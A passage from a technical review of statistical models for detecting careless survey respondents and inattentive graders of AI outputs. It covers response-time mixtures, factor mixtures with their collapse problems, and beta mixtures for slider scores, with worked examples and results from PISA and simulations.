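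P(xᵢⱼ = k) / P(xᵢⱼ = k − 1) = exp(αⱼθᵢ − δⱼₖ)

where αⱼ is the item's discrimination and δⱼₖ is the difficulty of the step up to category k. A careless person chooses category k with a probability κₖ that is the same for every person and item. Random clicks, straight lines and zigzags can all fall into this class, provided they don't reflect the trait.

The model uses the logarithm of each answer time, because most times are short and a few are very long:

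Attentive: ln tᵢⱼ ~ Normal(bⱼ − τᵢ − γdᵢⱼ, σ²_A)

Careless: ln tᵢⱼ ~ Normal(b_C, σ²_C)

The term bⱼ is the time item j requires, and τᵢ is person i's speed. The term dᵢⱼ is the distance between the person's trait and the middle of the item's scale. People who are sure of their answer tend to give it faster, and γ is the size of this effect. The time taken to give a careless answer depends on neither the person nor the item.

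The model identifies the careless class by requiring every bⱼ to be at least as large as b_C. Careless answers are therefore typically no slower than attentive ones, although the two distributions can overlap and a slow answer can still be careless. The model also assumes that people stay in the same state throughout a screen, that they work at a steady speed whenever they are attentive, and that answers and times are independent given a person's state, trait and speed.

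### A fast answer and a slow one

Suppose a screen contains one item, and 10% of people are careless on it. Two people with the same trait and speed both choose "agree". Attentive people with that trait and speed would choose it 50% of the time, and careless people 40%. An attentive answer typically takes 5 seconds and a careless one 2 seconds, and the standard deviation of the log times is 0.5 in both classes. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for fast readers, whose attentive answers typically take 2.5 seconds.

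| Evidence | Probability of carelessness, average reader | Probability of carelessness, fast reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree", time unknown | 8% | 8% |
| "Agree" after 1.5 seconds | 58% | 11% |
| "Agree" after 6 seconds | 0.8% | 4% |

For an average reader, a response time of 1.5 seconds is about 15 times as probable under carelessness as under attention, while a time of 6 seconds is about 10 times as probable under attention. Evidence accumulates quickly across answers on the same screen. If the screen had two such items and the average reader answered "agree" to both in 1.5 seconds each, the probability of carelessness would be 94%.

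A 1.5-second answer is much less suspicious from a fast reader than from a slow one, but the model has to estimate a person's speed from their other answers. If they were careless on almost every screen, those answers provide little information about their normal reading speed.

### The simulation and the German students

Ulitzsch and colleagues first tested the model on simulated answers that included random clicking, random choices near the ends of the scale, straight lines and diagonal lines. When response times were recorded for each item, the estimates were accurate even though careless answers were rare.

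Many surveys record only the total time per screen. For these, the researchers used a simpler version of the model, which treats each person as either careless or attentive throughout. In simulated data, it estimated that 9.4% of people were careless when the true figure was 5%, but it still estimated the correlations between traits correctly. The simulated answers followed the full model's assumptions, so errors could be larger with real data.

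The researchers then analysed answers from 2,847 German students in the 2015 round of PISA, an international study of 15-year-olds. One screen had seven items about environmental awareness, and another had five about enjoyment of science. The model classified 8.0% of students as careless on the first screen and 3.9% on the second.

A typical careless answer took 2.1 seconds. Attentive answers took about twice as long on the second item of the environmental screen, but attentive students sped up, and by the last item their answers typically took no more time than careless ones. Attentiveness also correlated with environmental awareness (.24) and enjoyment of science (.17), so removing the careless students would leave a sample slightly higher in both.

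For comparison, the researchers checked the same students against three thresholds in sequence, for time, runs of identical answers and Mahalanobis distance. The strict version flagged students who averaged less than 1 second per item, gave identical answers to every item, or had a distance beyond the 99th percentile expected for ordinary answers. The lenient version raised the time limit to 2 seconds, required only five identical answers out of seven on the first screen and four out of five on the second, and used the 95th percentile.

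| Method | Share classified as careless |
|---|---|
| Model, time for each item | 6.3% of answers |
| Model, total screen time | 8.3% of students |
| Model, average of the item times | 11.1% of students |
| Model, screen time after the first answer | 13.0% of students |
| Three strict thresholds | 9.9% of students |
| Three lenient thresholds | 22.8% of students |

Moving the thresholds more than doubled the share of students flagged, but it also cleared 44 students whom the strict version had flagged. This can happen because Mahalanobis distance depends on who remains in the sample after the earlier checks.

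The model avoids these cutoffs, but its estimates also doubled depending on how the researchers measured time. In the two versions with the highest estimates, attentive and careless students had nearly the same typical times, so it is doubtful that the careless class was rushing. Students flagged by both sets of thresholds had much lower attentiveness scores under the model, but the thresholds and the model both use time, so their agreement is weak evidence that either measures carelessness.

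### Weighting people by screen time

The full model is slow to fit to large surveys. In their 2023 study, Ulitzsch and colleagues used a simpler method that separates the times from the answers. It treats the log times on one screen as a mixture of normal distributions:

f(ln t) = Σ_c π_c Normal(μ_c, σ²_c)

The researchers try mixtures of one to nine distributions and choose among them with the BIC. If the chosen mixture has at least two distributions, they label the one with the lowest average as careless. They then weight each person by one minus the posterior probability that the person belongs to that distribution. In any later analysis, someone with a 70% probability of being careless counts as 0.3 of a person. A time cutoff is a special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

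They applied the method to 48 scales from the 2018 PISA questionnaire, answered by 403,117 students in 68 groups defined by country and language. On average, about 6% of students were careless on a scale. For an otherwise typical scale, the expected share of careless students rose from 3% on the first screen they analysed to 10% on the last.

Fixed cutoffs flagged very different shares of cases in the same data. A limit of 2 seconds per item flagged 53% of cases on average, and on three scales it flagged everyone. A limit of 1 second flagged 3%, and a limit of 30% of the group's average time flagged 0.04%.

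The probability of carelessness also had an average correlation of .67 with the number of items a student left blank. That supports the method, but skipping items also saves time, so some correlation would appear whatever the reason for skipping. Among students who answered every item on a scale, the average probability of carelessness was 2%.

The weights made little difference to most comparisons between groups. Group averages typically moved by 0.01 standard deviations, but they moved by 0.17 on the most affected scale.

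Labelling the fastest group as careless can misclassify many people. Among Italian-speaking students in Italy, the method classified 90% as careless on one scale. Their response times had a single peak with long tails, and the mixture model fitted them with two distributions whose averages were almost equal. The larger distribution had the slightly lower average, so the method labelled it careless. The method found a careless group in all but 0.15% of its analyses, which may reflect both widespread carelessness and the fact that real response times rarely follow a single normal curve.

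### How attention changes

Screen-time weighting treats each scale separately. Vogelsmeier and colleagues instead modelled how people move between attention and carelessness. In their latent Markov model, a person's current state depends on the previous one, and the probability of a change depends on how much time has passed. They inferred the states from answers rather than response times, using the two-class questionnaire model of Uglanova and colleagues.

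The participants received six questionnaires a day about how satisfied they were at that moment. The model classified about 8% of the 4,335 completed questionnaires as careless. An attentive participant had a 98% probability of being attentive an hour later, and a careless one had an 82% probability of still being careless. Over two hours, roughly the time between questionnaires, the probability of staying attentive was 96% and the probability of staying careless was 68%.

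Once they had lapsed, people who wanted fewer questionnaires per day had a 91% probability of staying careless over an hour, compared with 63% for the others. Carelessness was less likely in the evening than in the morning, contrary to what the researchers had expected. These figures are based on classifications with an estimated error of 29% for the careless state and 1% for the attentive one.

Response times from repeated questionnaires need a correction for practice, which could otherwise look like declining effort. Vogelsmeier and colleagues describe an earlier model in which attentive people's response times fall as they get used to the questions, quickly at first and then more slowly. But some people do rush as the burden grows. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* cites end-of-study interviews with participants who had tried to reduce the burden of a study lasting many months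 by answering quickly. Their answers had also become more neutral over time.

In a single long questionnaire, it may be more useful to estimate the item at which someone stops paying attention. Welz and Alfons do this with CODERS, which tracks two measures along each person's answers. The first is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the answers into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. Random answers are hard to reconstruct, so the error should grow when random clicking begins. The second is the length of any repeating pattern that an answer belongs to, such as 3-3-3 or 1-2-1-2. CODERS then uses a statistical test to find an item after which the averages of these measures differ clearly from those before it.

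Welz and Alfons simulated 500 people answering 300 items, some of whom became careless partway through. When CODERS detected a change, its estimate of where carelessness began was off by two or three items on average. When carelessness could begin almost anywhere in the questionnaire, CODERS missed between 18% and 26% of careless people, depending on how strict the test was. It caught nearly everyone who straightlined or repeated a pattern, but missed more than half of those who clicked at random. It also failed to detect people who became careless and then recovered.

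Among about 21,000 people who answered a 300-item personality questionnaire, CODERS flagged between 181 and 856 (0.9% to 4.1%), depending on how strict the test was. On average, the estimated change in how they answered came near item 145. One of them seemed to start carelessly and become attentive later, so a detected change does not always mark the start of carelessness.

Welz and Alfons suggest adding response times as a third measure but have not validated this. Even an attentive person's times would change if the items became longer or shorter partway through.

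### Reading times for AI outputs

The results above all come from questionnaires, where an answer usually takes a few seconds. Grading AI outputs can take much longer. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 people rated feedback on stories and took a median of 82 seconds per example. Raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities and took a median of 5.2 minutes. Annotators in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) were told to expect 2 to 5 minutes per item, depending on the length and complexity of the responses. A cutoff of 2 seconds per item, which is common for questionnaires, would be too low to be useful for any of these tasks.

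The response-time model could in principle handle such differences, since each item has its own required time bⱼ. But estimating bⱼ requires answers from many people, and an AI output may receive only one or two grades. Evaluators could instead predict the reading time from the output's length, but length is only a rough guide because a grader can reject a long answer in the wrong language after one sentence.

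Expertise makes short times harder to interpret. The seven raters in the story study had median times from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Reading a pair in 108 seconds requires a speed of about 500 words a minute and leaves no time for the six ratings. The researchers nevertheless kept one unusually fast rater, who had studied English and read professionally, after checking that removing this rater did not distort the overall result. This check doesn't show whether the rater read the stories, because one careless rater among seven might change an average very little.

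Long times are no easier to interpret, because a grader may open an output, leave the page and return hours later. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three people scored each conversation in an educational assessment. The median time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was over 24 hours. The researchers capped each person's times at that person's 95th percentile and then standardised them within each person, which suited their aim of measuring how difficult each decision was. The same method would be poor at finding careless graders, because someone who rushed through everything would end up with ordinary-looking times.

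The mixture models do not solve this problem either. Ulitzsch and colleagues had to remove item times above 90 seconds before their 2021 model would produce stable estimates. In their 2023 study, some very long times received a raised probability of carelessness only because the careless distribution was wide. If it had been narrow, the same times would have counted as evidence of attention. A grader who takes a break and then clicks without reading could therefore look careless or attentive, depending on the shape of the fitted distributions.

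The time graders spend working has no simple relation to the quality of their grades. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected the wrong ones. Accurate and inaccurate decisions both took 55 seconds on average. In a model that adjusted for other factors, spending longer was associated with higher accuracy and fewer missed errors, but also more unnecessary corrections.

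Response times are most useful for detecting carelessness when they are too short for the task. For example, a grader who scores a 900-word output after three seconds cannot have read all of it. Five minutes is long enough to read it, but a grader who takes that long may still not have done so.

### Latency in language models

When the grader is a language model, its response time, or latency, is not even a rough measure of attention. A typical language model processes all the text it receives before starting its reply, so it does not save time by skipping the output it is supposed to grade. It then generates the reply piece by piece, so latency depends on the length of the reply as well as the length of the text. It also depends on the size of the model, the hardware and how many other requests the server is handling. The same grading request can therefore take twice as long at a busy hour.

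There is no basis for assuming that an AI grader's careless answers are typically faster than its careful ones. A grader that gives every output 4 out of 5 can take just as long as one whose scores follow the quality of the outputs. Asking for a written justification slows both.

Some models write out their reasoning before giving a score, and the length of this reasoning is a closer measure of effort than latency. But a model can write at length without using the relevant parts of the output it is grading, or need only a few words for an obvious case. Unusual latency can still point to a technical fault. For example, a very fast reply may mean the system returned a stored answer or part of the output never reached the model.

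## Unbounded scores and mixtures of normal distributions

A five-point scale limits how far apart two scores can be, but some scores in AI evaluation have no upper limit. Translation penalties grow with each error the annotator finds. Under the scheme in *Learning from others' mistakes*, twelve major errors result in a penalty of 60 points. In magnitude estimation, a method from research on perception, the grader gives a reference output a number such as 100 and scores the others in proportion, so an answer that seems three times as good gets 300. A reward model, a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives each answer a single number of any size, positive or negative.

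The normal distribution is a common choice for unbounded scores, and several groups of psychologists have built mixtures of normal distributions to find careless respondents. They tested these models on questionnaires and simulated answers, so applying the models to graders of AI outputs is an extrapolation.

### One normal distribution for each class

These models are factor mixtures. A factor model explains correlated answers by a few underlying traits, and the mixture adds the two hidden classes. In the basic version, the score that person i gives to item j follows one of two distributions:

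Attentive: xᵢⱼ ~ N(μⱼ + λⱼθᵢ, σⱼ)

Careless: xᵢⱼ ~ N(μ_C, σ_C)

The first entry in each bracket is the average and the second is the standard deviation. If the items are AI outputs, μⱼ is the average score that attentive graders give output j, θᵢ is the grader's severity, λⱼ is how strongly severity affects the score for that output, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the honest error. The careless distribution is the same for every output.

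Suppose we know what score to expect from an attentive grader for each output, after allowing for severity. The residual r is the actual score minus the expected one. Attentive residuals follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Careless residuals also average 0 but have a variance of 9, so their standard deviation is 3. If 10% of graders are careless, the odds of carelessness after one score are

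(0.1 / 0.9) × (1/3) × exp(4r² / 9)

The factor of 1/3 appears because the careless distribution spreads its probability over a range three times as wide. A score is more likely to be careless than attentive only when it lies more than 2.72 units from its expected value. Only 36% of careless scores lie that far out, as do 0.65% of attentive ones.

For ten scores from the same grader, the evidence multiplies:

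(0.1 / 0.9) × (1/3)¹⁰ × exp(4/9 × the sum of the ten squared residuals)

With ten scores, the rule flags a grader as careless when the root-mean-square residual (the square root of the average squared residual) is above 1.72. It catches 97% of careless graders and wrongly flags 0.1% of attentive ones. No single score has to be alarming, since one residual of 1.8 gives only a 14% probability of carelessness, while ten of that size give 77%.

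Real graders would be harder to classify, because the analyst has to estimate the expected scores from the same graders, including the careless ones. If only two people graded an output and they disagree, the analyst can't tell from the residuals which of them was wrong.

The ten-score rule can also miss straightliners whose repeated score is near the middle. It catches them only if the root-mean-square difference between that score and the expected scores is more than 1.72.

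### Random scores on an infinite line

On a five-point scale, clicking at random naturally means giving each category a 20% chance. Unbounded scores have no such uniform distribution, because equal probabilities for every one-unit interval would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one. The analyst therefore has to assume some shape for the distribution of careless scores. Kim's method of leaving the shape unspecified doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on a finite list of possible scores.

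A careless distribution wide enough to cover anything a careless grader could type gives each particular score a low density, so each score counts against carelessness. In the table, the true standard deviation of careless residuals stays at 3 while the analyst's assumed value varies.

| Assumed standard deviation of careless residuals | Residual needed, one score | Root-mean-square residual needed, ten scores | Careless graders caught with ten scores |
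|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 97% |
| 30 | 3.35 | 2.69 | 62% |
| 300 | 3.98 | 3.44 | 21% |

Estimating the width from the data avoids this if there are enough careless graders. In a pool of 50 graders with five careless ones, the estimate depends heavily on who those five are.

Modelling careless scores with a normal distribution also assumes that they form a single bell curve, although people who type numbers without reading may well favour round ones such as 0, 50 and 100. Uglanova and colleagues point out that linear factor models can't represent classes whose answers have differently shaped distributions, such as a bell curve for attentive people and a flat distribution for careless ones. This is one reason normal mixtures do badly on slider scores.

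### Giving the careless class more structure

Roman and colleagues (2024) and Zhang, Ulitzsch and Domingue (2025) use the basic careless distribution, but Roman and colleagues also let a person's attention change during the questionnaire, and Zhang and colleagues also include response times. Uglanova and colleagues list both among the models that ignore differences in which answers careless people prefer. Such a model uses the same wide distribution for a grader who always gives about 5 and one who always gives about 40, even though each is very consistent.

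In *A little garbage in, lots of garbage out*, Arias, Garrido and colleagues (2020) give the careless class its own factor, which they call "whatever". They first recode the reversed items so that a high score always indicates more of the trait. In the attentive class, every item then has a loading of 1, meaning that its score rises with the trait. In the careless class, the loading is 1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones, because someone who agrees with everything scores high on ordinary items and, after recoding, low on reversed ones.

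Let P be the sum of a respondent's deviations from the item averages on the ordinary items, and N the same sum on the recoded reversed items. If the two classes have the same variances and all items are equally precise, the model's evidence about which class a respondent belongs to depends only on the product P × N. Extraverts who read the items are high on both sums and introverts are low on both, so their products are positive. Someone who agrees with everything has a negative product. Someone who clicks at random is equally likely to have a positive or negative product, so the model has little evidence for classifying them. Arias and colleagues describe the model as especially sensitive to straightlining.

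They tried it on two groups of Americans recruited through Prolific, all answering on five-point scales. The first group, 725 people, rated how well 36 adjectives described them. The adjectives formed 18 pairs of opposites, such as "bold" and "timid", six for each of three traits. The second group, 405 people, answered six statements about optimism near the end of a 150-item session. The model flagged 4.7% of people on conscientiousness, 6% on emotional stability, 7.3% on extroversion and 10% on optimism.

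An attention check, which told people to leave an item blank, supports these flags. In the first group, between 40% and 53% of the flagged people failed it, depending on the trait, compared with 2% to 3% of the rest. The difference was smaller in the second group, where 16% of the flagged people failed it, compared with 2% of the rest.

Arias and colleagues also asked seven questions unrelated to one another, such as whether advertising insults one's intelligence. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of items correlate, should be about zero for such questions. It was between −.05 and .04 among unflagged people and between .38 and .57 among flagged people, who apparently tended to choose answers on the same side of the scale whatever the question.

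The flags were less consistent from one trait to another. The model flagged 78 people on at least one of the first three traits, but 46 of them on only one. Adjectives for all three traits appeared mixed together in random order, so a lapse of attention should have affected all three. Some of these 46 people may have been only slightly careless, but others were probably misclassified.

The factor models that theory predicts fitted the answers unacceptably badly with everyone included, but they all fitted well once the flagged people were removed. This comparison is partly circular, because the mixture picks out people whose answers contradict the predicted model. Still, if the flagged people really were careless, it shows that fewer than one person in ten can be enough to make a correct theory look wrong.

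Arias and colleagues set each item's average to be the same in both classes, which would cause trouble in AI evaluation. For a batch of AI outputs, those averages reflect how good the outputs are, so the model would imply that careless graders, as a group, score better outputs higher. Graders who ignore the outputs have no reason to do this. Analysts should drop this constraint when the items are AI outputs.

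In *A Constrained Factor Mixture Model for Detecting Careless Responses* (2023), Kam and Cheung argue that the earlier models make overly restrictive assumptions and miss some kinds of careless respondents. They designed their model to catch both random answers and long runs of identical ones. They compared it with two earlier models, using answers from 1,455 people and simulated data. Their model fitted better, agreed more closely with other signs of carelessness and classified people more accurately.

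### Catching whatever doesn't fit

Most AI grading tasks have no reversed items, so a method that works without them would be useful. Cao, Finos and colleagues (2023) propose one in *A novel CFA+EFA model to detect aberrant respondents*. It looks for both carelessness and faking (distorting answers to make a particular impression). They object that existing methods, including Kam and Cheung's, rely on reversed items or other outside indicators and hardly model the structure of the bad answers.

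Their attentive class follows a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), in which the analyst states in advance which items measure which trait. The other class follows an exploratory factor analysis (EFA), in which every item may depend on every factor. Writing xᵢ for person i's whole list of answers, the two classes are

Attentive: xᵢ ~ N(Λ₁μ, Λ₁ΦΛ₁ᵀ + Θ)

Aberrant: xᵢ ~ N(Λ₂ν, Λ₂Λ₂ᵀ + Ψ)

The first entry is again the mean, but the second is now the covariance matrix of the answers. Λ₁ and Λ₂ contain the loadings. Λ₁ has a zero wherever the analyst specifies that an item doesn't measure a trait, and Λ₂ has no such zeros. The traits in the attentive class have means μ and correlations Φ, and the factors in the second class have means ν. Θ and Ψ contain the error variances. When a group's answers vary together in a way that the zeros in Λ₁ rule out, the model can assign that group to the second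 class.

This flexibility requires estimating many more parameters. With 30 items, one trait, two exploratory factors and one covariate (an outside fact about each person that helps predict the class), the model has 155 parameters, compared with two for the basic careless distribution. The analyst also has to choose the number of exploratory factors. Cao and colleagues find that one factor works well for faking, but carelessness seems to require trying different numbers of factors.

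The first simulation used data sets of 1,000 people answering 30 items with continuous scores, and varied the number of traits, exploratory factors and covariates. When 10% of people were aberrant, the model detected 82% to 88% of them with one covariate and 90% to 99% with two. Specificity was above 94% in both cases. For graders, response times or completion rates might serve as covariates.

The second simulation tested faking on an 11-point scale, with 250 or 1,000 people, of whom 20% or 40% faked. When the fakers exaggerated strongly, sensitivity was at least 93% and specificity at least 98%. When they exaggerated slightly, sensitivity ranged from 59% to 88% and specificity from 66% to 91%.

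Neither simulation included careless answers. The first drew its aberrant answers from the same model it then fitted, which is about the most favourable test possible. The first simulation is still the most relevant of these tests for unbounded scores, because Arias and colleagues used five-point answers and the faking study used 11 categories.

A class for graders who don't fit the main pattern can also include people who disagree for good reasons. Suppose most graders reward fluent translations, while a few specialists care mainly about technical terms. The specialists' scores would vary together in their own way, and the model could put these graders in the second class. The analyst would need other evidence, such as failed checks or impossibly short reading times, before calling that class careless.

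### When the careless class collapses onto one grader

Continuous scores create a problem that five-point scales don't have, because a normal density, unlike the probability of choosing a category, can exceed 1. At its centre the density is about 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. This is 0.4 when σ is 1 and 40 when σ is 0.01, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

Suppose one grader gives exactly 5 to all ten outputs. A fitting procedure can centre the careless class on 5 and shrink its standard deviation, σ_C. The density of those ten scores is proportional to 1/σ_C¹⁰, so each halving of σ_C multiplies it by 1,024. Everyone else's scores still have a positive density in the attentive class, so the likelihood of the whole data set can grow without limit, and no best-fitting solution exists.

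The EM algorithm may then assign a single straightliner to the careless class and classify all the other careless graders as attentive. Ten identical scores are plausible in practice, because an annotator who marks no errors in ten passages produces ten scores of zero, whether the translations were excellent or the annotator didn't read them.

The attentive class can collapse in the same way if it shrinks to one grader, because each output has its own average and error variance. The exploratory class in Cao and colleagues' model also has separate averages and error variances, so in principle it could collapse onto any one grader, whatever scores that grader gave.

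The simplest remedy is to set a minimum for every standard deviation. This guarantees a finite likelihood, but the minimum chosen affects the result. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 makes ten identical scores up to ten billion times as probable under the careless class. A minimum that reflects how finely people use the scale, such as half a point for whole-number scores, is easier to defend than an arbitrarily small one.

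Another remedy is to limit the ratio between the standard deviations, for example by requiring that neither be more than ten times the other. Unlike a fixed floor, this limit works the same way whether the scores run into the tens or the thousands. But the model then can't properly represent a careless class with a very narrow spread, such as graders who nearly always give 5, and it may count some of them as attentive.

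A Bayesian analysis can use a prior that makes tiny standard deviations improbable. As the standard deviation shrinks, the prior has to approach zero faster than the likelihood grows. A lognormal prior does, but a prior that just spreads its weight over all positive values may not, and ten identical scores can then dominate the result. The prior also pulls the estimated standard deviation toward the analyst's expectations, especially when few graders are careless.

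Analysts can also check for exact repetition before fitting a model and treat it as a separate behaviour. They would still have to decide whether ten zeros came from good translations or an idle annotator, but those zeros would no longer determine the shape of the distribution fitted to the careless class.

### Honest errors with heavy tails

The worked example assumed that honest errors follow a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. Real errors often have heavier tails, so most are small but a few are very large. The translation scheme makes this likely, because an annotator who decides that a passage is not a translation at all gives 25 points where a colleague might give 3.

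A grader with nine residuals of 1 and one of 5 has nine ordinary scores, but the squared residuals sum to 34, and the model assigns an 87% probability of carelessness. One misread passage, or one error that only this grader noticed, is enough to cause a false accusation.

The same problem can affect a whole data set. If honest scores have a single peak and long tails, a mixture of two normal distributions often fits them better than a single normal distribution, even when nobody is careless. The second distribution then describes the tails. The Italian students' response times in the PISA data were an example.

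A standard remedy is to model attentive graders' errors with a t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution in the middle but has heavier tails. Its degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. With four degrees of freedom, the probability that the grader is careless falls from 87% to 1%, because the nine ordinary scores now outweigh the single large error.

However, careless scores become harder to recognize. Given a single score, carelessness is the more likely explanation only if the residual is between about 4.2 and 8.8, whereas previously any residual above 2.72 was enough. The new range contains 16% of careless scores, down from 36% for the old one.

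The odd-looking upper limit of 8.8 follows from the assumptions. The tails of the t distribution eventually exceed those of any normal distribution, so the model attributes the most extreme scores to attentive graders. Giving the careless class heavy tails as well prevents this but makes the two classes more alike.

Having many scores per grader helps more than having many scores per output, because careless graders should produce poor scores repeatedly, while honest outliers should be scattered among many graders. This is a reason to classify graders by all their scores when possible, although doing so misses people who stop reading partway through.

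### Scores that graders give in proportion

Magnitude estimation needs another correction, because graders use numbers of different sizes. Suppose one grader gives three outputs 10, 20 and 40, and another gives them 100, 200 and 400. Both graders judge each output to be twice as good as the one before. But the second grader's raw scores have ten times the standard deviation, so a normal mixture could easily classify that grader as careless.

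Taking logarithms of the scores solves the problem. The first grader's scores become 2.3, 3.0 and 3.7, and the second grader's become 4.6, 5.3 and 6.0. The graders now differ by 2.3 on every output, and the severity term θᵢ can absorb this difference. Logarithms also shorten the long upper tail that proportional scores usually have.

Logarithms work less well for penalties, since a total of zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every total avoids this, but then equal ratios between totals no longer give equal differences. Leaving out the zeros would discard the grades for flawless translations. Logarithms also exaggerate the differences between small penalties. The gap between one punctuation error at 0.1 and one minor error at 1 becomes as large as the gap between totals of 2.5 and 25, so a trivial disagreement could count as strong evidence of carelessness.

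Taking logarithms of reward-model scores makes no sense, because many of them are negative and their zero point is arbitrary. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learns only from the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to all its scores would leave its predictions unchanged. To compare several reward models, the analyst has to estimate an offset and unit for each.

### Why standardizing first can hide carelessness

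Ji and colleagues standardize each grader's scores to remove differences in severity. This would also correct for different units, but it can destroy the evidence that a normal mixture depends on.

Suppose all ten outputs in a batch are equally good. In the worked example, attentive graders' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and careless graders' scores have a standard deviation of 3, so ten scores are enough to catch 97% of careless graders. Standardizing each grader's scores removes this difference by giving every grader a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the original scores were normal in both classes, the standardized scores have exactly the same distribution in both, and no statistical model can distinguish the classes from them.

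Standardization preserves some evidence if the outputs differ in quality, because it doesn't change correlations. If the expected scores have a standard deviation of 2 and honest errors have a standard deviation of 1, an attentive grader's scores have an expected correlation of about .89 with the expected scores, while a careless grader's correlation is zero apart from chance. But standardization removes any evidence from the grader's average and spread, such as totals that are far too low for the translations in the batch.

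It is therefore better to look for careless graders first, using the original scores or their logarithms, and to standardize afterwards. The model then has to estimate each grader's severity as well as carelessness, which requires several scores per grader. It may also need a separate spread for each grader, as in some models of peer grading, because an attentive grader who uses a wide range of scores is otherwise easy to mistake for a careless one. But if the spreads are unconstrained, the model can misclassify a careless grader as honest but imprecise, so the analyst has to limit how much the spreads of honest graders may differ.

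## Slider scores between two fixed ends

When graders score outputs by dragging a slider from 0 to 100, they can stop almost anywhere on the scale. The normal mixtures used for unbounded scores are a poor choice here because the scale has fixed ends. If attentive graders give an output 95 on average, nobody can go more than 5 points above that average, but a few may go 30 points below it. The scores bunch near the top and trail off downwards, whereas a normal distribution is symmetrical and would put some scores above 100.

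The ends also link the spread of the scores to their average. Scores averaging 50 can have a standard deviation as high as 50, if half the graders give 0 and half give 100, but scores averaging 95 can't have one above 22. Equally careful graders will therefore usually look more consistent on excellent outputs than on mediocre ones. A normal mixture can give each output its own spread, but it doesn't account for lenient graders having less room at the top of the scale than severe ones.

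*Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that, for the same translations, the scores annotators set by hand were spread between 0 and 100, while the unbounded error penalties bunched near zero.

Psychologists call a slider with two fixed ends a visual analogue scale. In *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, Zhang, Domingue and colleagues (2025) built a mixture model for this scale from beta distributions, which are also bounded at both ends. They tested the model on simulated answers and on one questionnaire, but not on graders of AI outputs.

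### A beta distribution for each class

After dividing every score by 100, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1, the density of a beta distribution is

f(x) = x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average is a / (a + b), so a large a pulls scores towards the top and a large b pulls them towards the bottom. Raising both together narrows the distribution. Three examples show how much the shape can change:

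| Distribution | Shape | Scores within 10 points of either end | Scores from 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Flat | 20% | 20% |
| Beta(5, 5) | One hump in the middle | 0.2% | 47% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | U-shaped, high at both ends | 41% | 13% |

For attentive people, Zhang and colleagues use the beta item response model, which Noel and Dauvier introduced in 2007. Person i's answer to item j follows a beta distribution with

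aᵢⱼ = exp[(wⱼθᵢ − δⱼ + τⱼ) / 2]

bᵢⱼ = exp[(−wⱼθᵢ + δⱼ + τⱼ) / 2]

Here θᵢ is the person's trait, and wⱼ is 1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. The difficulty δⱼ lowers everyone's answers to the item. If the items are AI outputs, θᵢ becomes the grader's leniency, and worse outputs have a higher δⱼ. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp[−(wⱼθᵢ − δⱼ)])

The remaining term, τⱼ, is called "dispersion", although a higher value means less spread. It doesn't affect the expected score. With τⱼ at 2, an attentive grader's scores for an output have a standard deviation of 20 points if their average is 50, but only 11 points if their average is 88. The model therefore allows for the narrowing near the ends without an extra parameter.

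The model assumes that all careless answers follow the same distribution, Beta(m, n), for every person and item. As in the two-class model for five-point scales, the careless class combines different kinds of carelessness, so Zhang and colleagues expect the distribution's shape to be only approximately right.

### A worked example

Suppose a grader scores a good output and a poor one. Attentive graders of average leniency score the good output according to Beta(8, 2), with an average of 80, and the poor one according to Beta(2, 8), with an average of 20. The densities are 72x⁷(1 − x) and 72x(1 − x)⁷. Careless graders make up 10% of the pool and follow Beta(1, 1), whose density is 1 everywhere.

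The grader gives both outputs 80. For an attentive grader, the density is 72 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 = 3.02 for the good output and 72 × 0.8 × 0.2⁷ = 0.00074 for the poor one, and the product is 0.0022. For a careless grader, the product is 1. Bayes' rule gives

P(careless) = 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0022) = 0.98

If the grader had scored the poor output 70, the probability would be 77%. It would be 34% for a score of 60 and 1% for a score of 20.

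These figures assume we know the grader's leniency. For a very lenient grader, who when attentive would average 94 for the good output and 50 for the poor one, two scores of 80 give a probability of only 26%. The model has to estimate leniency from the same scores, and two scores are far too few for that.

### Cutoff or ranking

Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 people answering ten items, half of them reversed, and made between 5% and 40% of the people careless. The careless people followed one of three patterns. Some answered at random but mostly near the two ends, following Beta(0.5, 0.5). Others each stayed within 20 points of one end, left or right, regardless of the item's wording. The rest answered at random around the middle. Only the first pattern came from a beta distribution, so the other two tested whether the model still worked when careless answers didn't fit its assumptions.

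The researchers then classified people in two ways. One method flagged anyone whose estimated probability of being attentive was below 0.5. The other ranked people by that probability and flagged those with the lowest values, up to the number the model estimated to be careless. If the estimate was 8%, for example, it flagged the lowest 24 people.

The error rates need translating. In *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, "attentive" is the positive finding, so the "false positive rate" is the share of careless people the method missed. With "careless" as the positive finding, the sensitivities were:

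| Careless pattern | Cutoff, 5% careless | Ranking, 5% careless | Cutoff, 15% careless | Ranking, 15% careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly near both ends | 52.3% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| Always near one end | 88.1% | 94.7% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| Random around the middle | 54.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% | 96.0% |

When careless people were rare, the cutoff missed up to 48% of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the prior. Each person has their own probability of being attentive, πᵢ, and the model pulls it towards the average for the whole sample, π_P. Because each person belongs to only one class, the estimate for a given π_P works out as

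(ν π_P + pᵢ) / (ν + 1)

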